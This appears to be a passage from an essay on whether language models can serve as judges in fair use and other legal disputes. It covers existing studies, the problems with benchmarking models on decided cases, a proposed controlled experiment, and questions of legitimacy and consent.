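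Courts have begun to use models in this way. A federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by Posner. The judge found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

Supporters hope that language models' answers will replace a judge's personal sense of language with evidence. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that this makes judging more objective. If the answer depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, a judge who tries several prompts and quotes the best answer has as much freedom as before, and readers are less able to see how the judge used it.

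Reasonableness is harder to assess than the meaning of a word. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) asks whether models can predict how ordinary people judge what is reasonable, such as how fast to drive on a busy street. The alternatives to using models all have weaknesses. Critics accuse judges of relying on elite intuitions. Jury selection and the contest between lawyers bias juries, and only wealthy litigants can afford surveys.

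Predicting people's judgments avoids the mistake, identified by Sheppard, of measuring average conduct and calling it reasonable. Most drivers may go too fast in fog and still say that doing so is unreasonable. But the method suits only legal tests that depend on what people think. The EU test for pastiche is one, since it depends on whether somebody who knows the original would recognise a creative dialogue with it. A court deciding fair use, however, would learn very little about the four factors from a finding that 70% of the public thought it fair to upload a whole film that was no longer in cinemas.

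### The missing experiment on fair use

No published experiment appears to have given a current model the full file of a fair use dispute and compared its decisions with those of judges, as Posner and Saran did for choice of law. The nearest results concern other areas of law. In a 2023 study that Posner and Saran cite, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 78% of court outcomes in cases about fiduciary duties, the obligations of people such as trustees to act in someone else's interest. Fiduciary duties depend on context, as fair use does, but judging a trustee's conduct towards a beneficiary has little in common with judging a parody.

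Posner and Saran avoided real cases for several reasons. Each applies especially strongly to the obvious test of a model on fair use, which is to give it cases that courts have already decided and count how many it gets right.

A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly processed *Campbell*, the Supreme Court's parody decision, and much commentary on it. If it gives the right answer, it may be recalling the result. Removing the names would not help much, because a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" is unusual enough that the facts could still identify the case. Researchers could use only cases decided after the model's training ended, but Beebe found only about eleven fair use opinions a year. If a model got eight of eleven right, its true accuracy could be from about 39% to 94%.

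Published opinions rarely include the whole record or all the parties' arguments. Judges usually summarize the facts after deciding the case, and may leave out those that didn't matter to the result. A model given that summary gets a shorter and more helpful file than the judge had.

Most disputes end without a published opinion, and those that produce one are not typical. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 disputes are easy and settle, while 100 are close and go to judgment. A model that is right about 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the close ones is right about 94% overall, but a test on published cases would measure 60%. That figure would understate the model's accuracy on ordinary uploads, though it would be a reasonable estimate for the reviews and parodies that cause arguments.

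In one South Dakota version of the car accident case, 54% of the judges chose Nebraska law and 46% chose Kansas law after reading the same file. Even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would have agreed with a randomly chosen judge from that group only 54% of the time. A real case normally has one trial judge, so researchers can't see how other judges would have decided it, and they would count a model as wrong for disagreeing with that judge.

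*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* deals with disagreement among judges by averaging. It compares prison sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two invented criminal cases, using the judges' average as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. An average makes sense for the length of a prison term, but a fair use decision is yes or no. Averaging those decisions would give the share of judges who would allow a use, and a platform would still have to choose what to do when that share was 50%.

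According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Alston and Lehr argue that some of these difficulties would remain no matter how much data was available. They point to cases with new kinds of facts, cases where the facts are settled but it is still unclear which side of a legal line they fall on, and cases that require weighing values with no common measure. Fair use regularly produces all three. A skilled model could describe such a case very well, but its description wouldn't determine how the case should be decided.

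A controlled experiment would avoid much of this. Researchers could write a full case file about the film review and vary two facts. The reviewer would criticise the scene she shows in half of the versions and use it as decoration in the rest. The film's owner would be a large corporation in half and an individual film-maker in the rest, with the same loss of sales in either case. Only the first difference should matter legally, although Sag found that defendants did better against individuals.

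Such a test would measure whether criticism makes a finding of fair use more likely and whether the owner's identity affects the finding, so it wouldn't need a correct answer for each file. The war-crimes study worked the same way. Giving the same files to a panel of judges would show how much the judges disagree. Researchers would have to test separately whether a model could find these facts in a twelve-minute video.

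### Persuasive reasons and legitimate judgment

A model could pass every test of this kind and its opinions could still be open to objection. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises supporters who treat a persuasive answer as proof of a principled process. It argues that their experiments prove the opposite, that a program can produce "persuasive, law-like rhetoric" without legal reasoning. The article accepts that models are already good at tasks such as writing computer code. Code that runs correctly is useful however it was produced, but people who lose a legal dispute are entitled to the actual grounds for the decision.

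A platform could send the film reviewer a polished page explaining that her video harms the market for the film, even though the model had no information about that market. Because the page would look like a judgment, she might be less likely to challenge it than a bare notice that her video had matched a reference file.

As with Burk's objection, the best reply is that judges are opaque too. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy apparently influenced the judges' decisions, yet none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons for affirming it, while Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's opinions. The judges had only an hour, which may explain these mismatches, but it hardly explains why none of them mentioned sympathy.

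The reply is convincing on reliability, because an auditor can test a model by changing one fact at a time. A company should therefore present the results of such tests as evidence for its model, and well-written explanations should count for very little.

But legitimacy requires more than reliability. Judges work within a system of appointments, appeals and public criticism, which Posner said in his lecture would be hard to reproduce artificially. Legitimacy matters most in close cases, where no test can show that one answer is correct and the parties can only ask who had the authority to choose. Posner would rather have a person "flip the coin" in such cases, because people could then argue about the choice.

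Consent can supply some of that authority. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven system for settling disputes privately, and Rizner suggests that parties to a contract could name a "model of record" in advance. Two companies with lawyers can negotiate such a clause or refuse to sign, but someone who uploads a video has to accept the platform's terms as they stand. A newspaper whose article a search engine delists may never have agreed to any terms.
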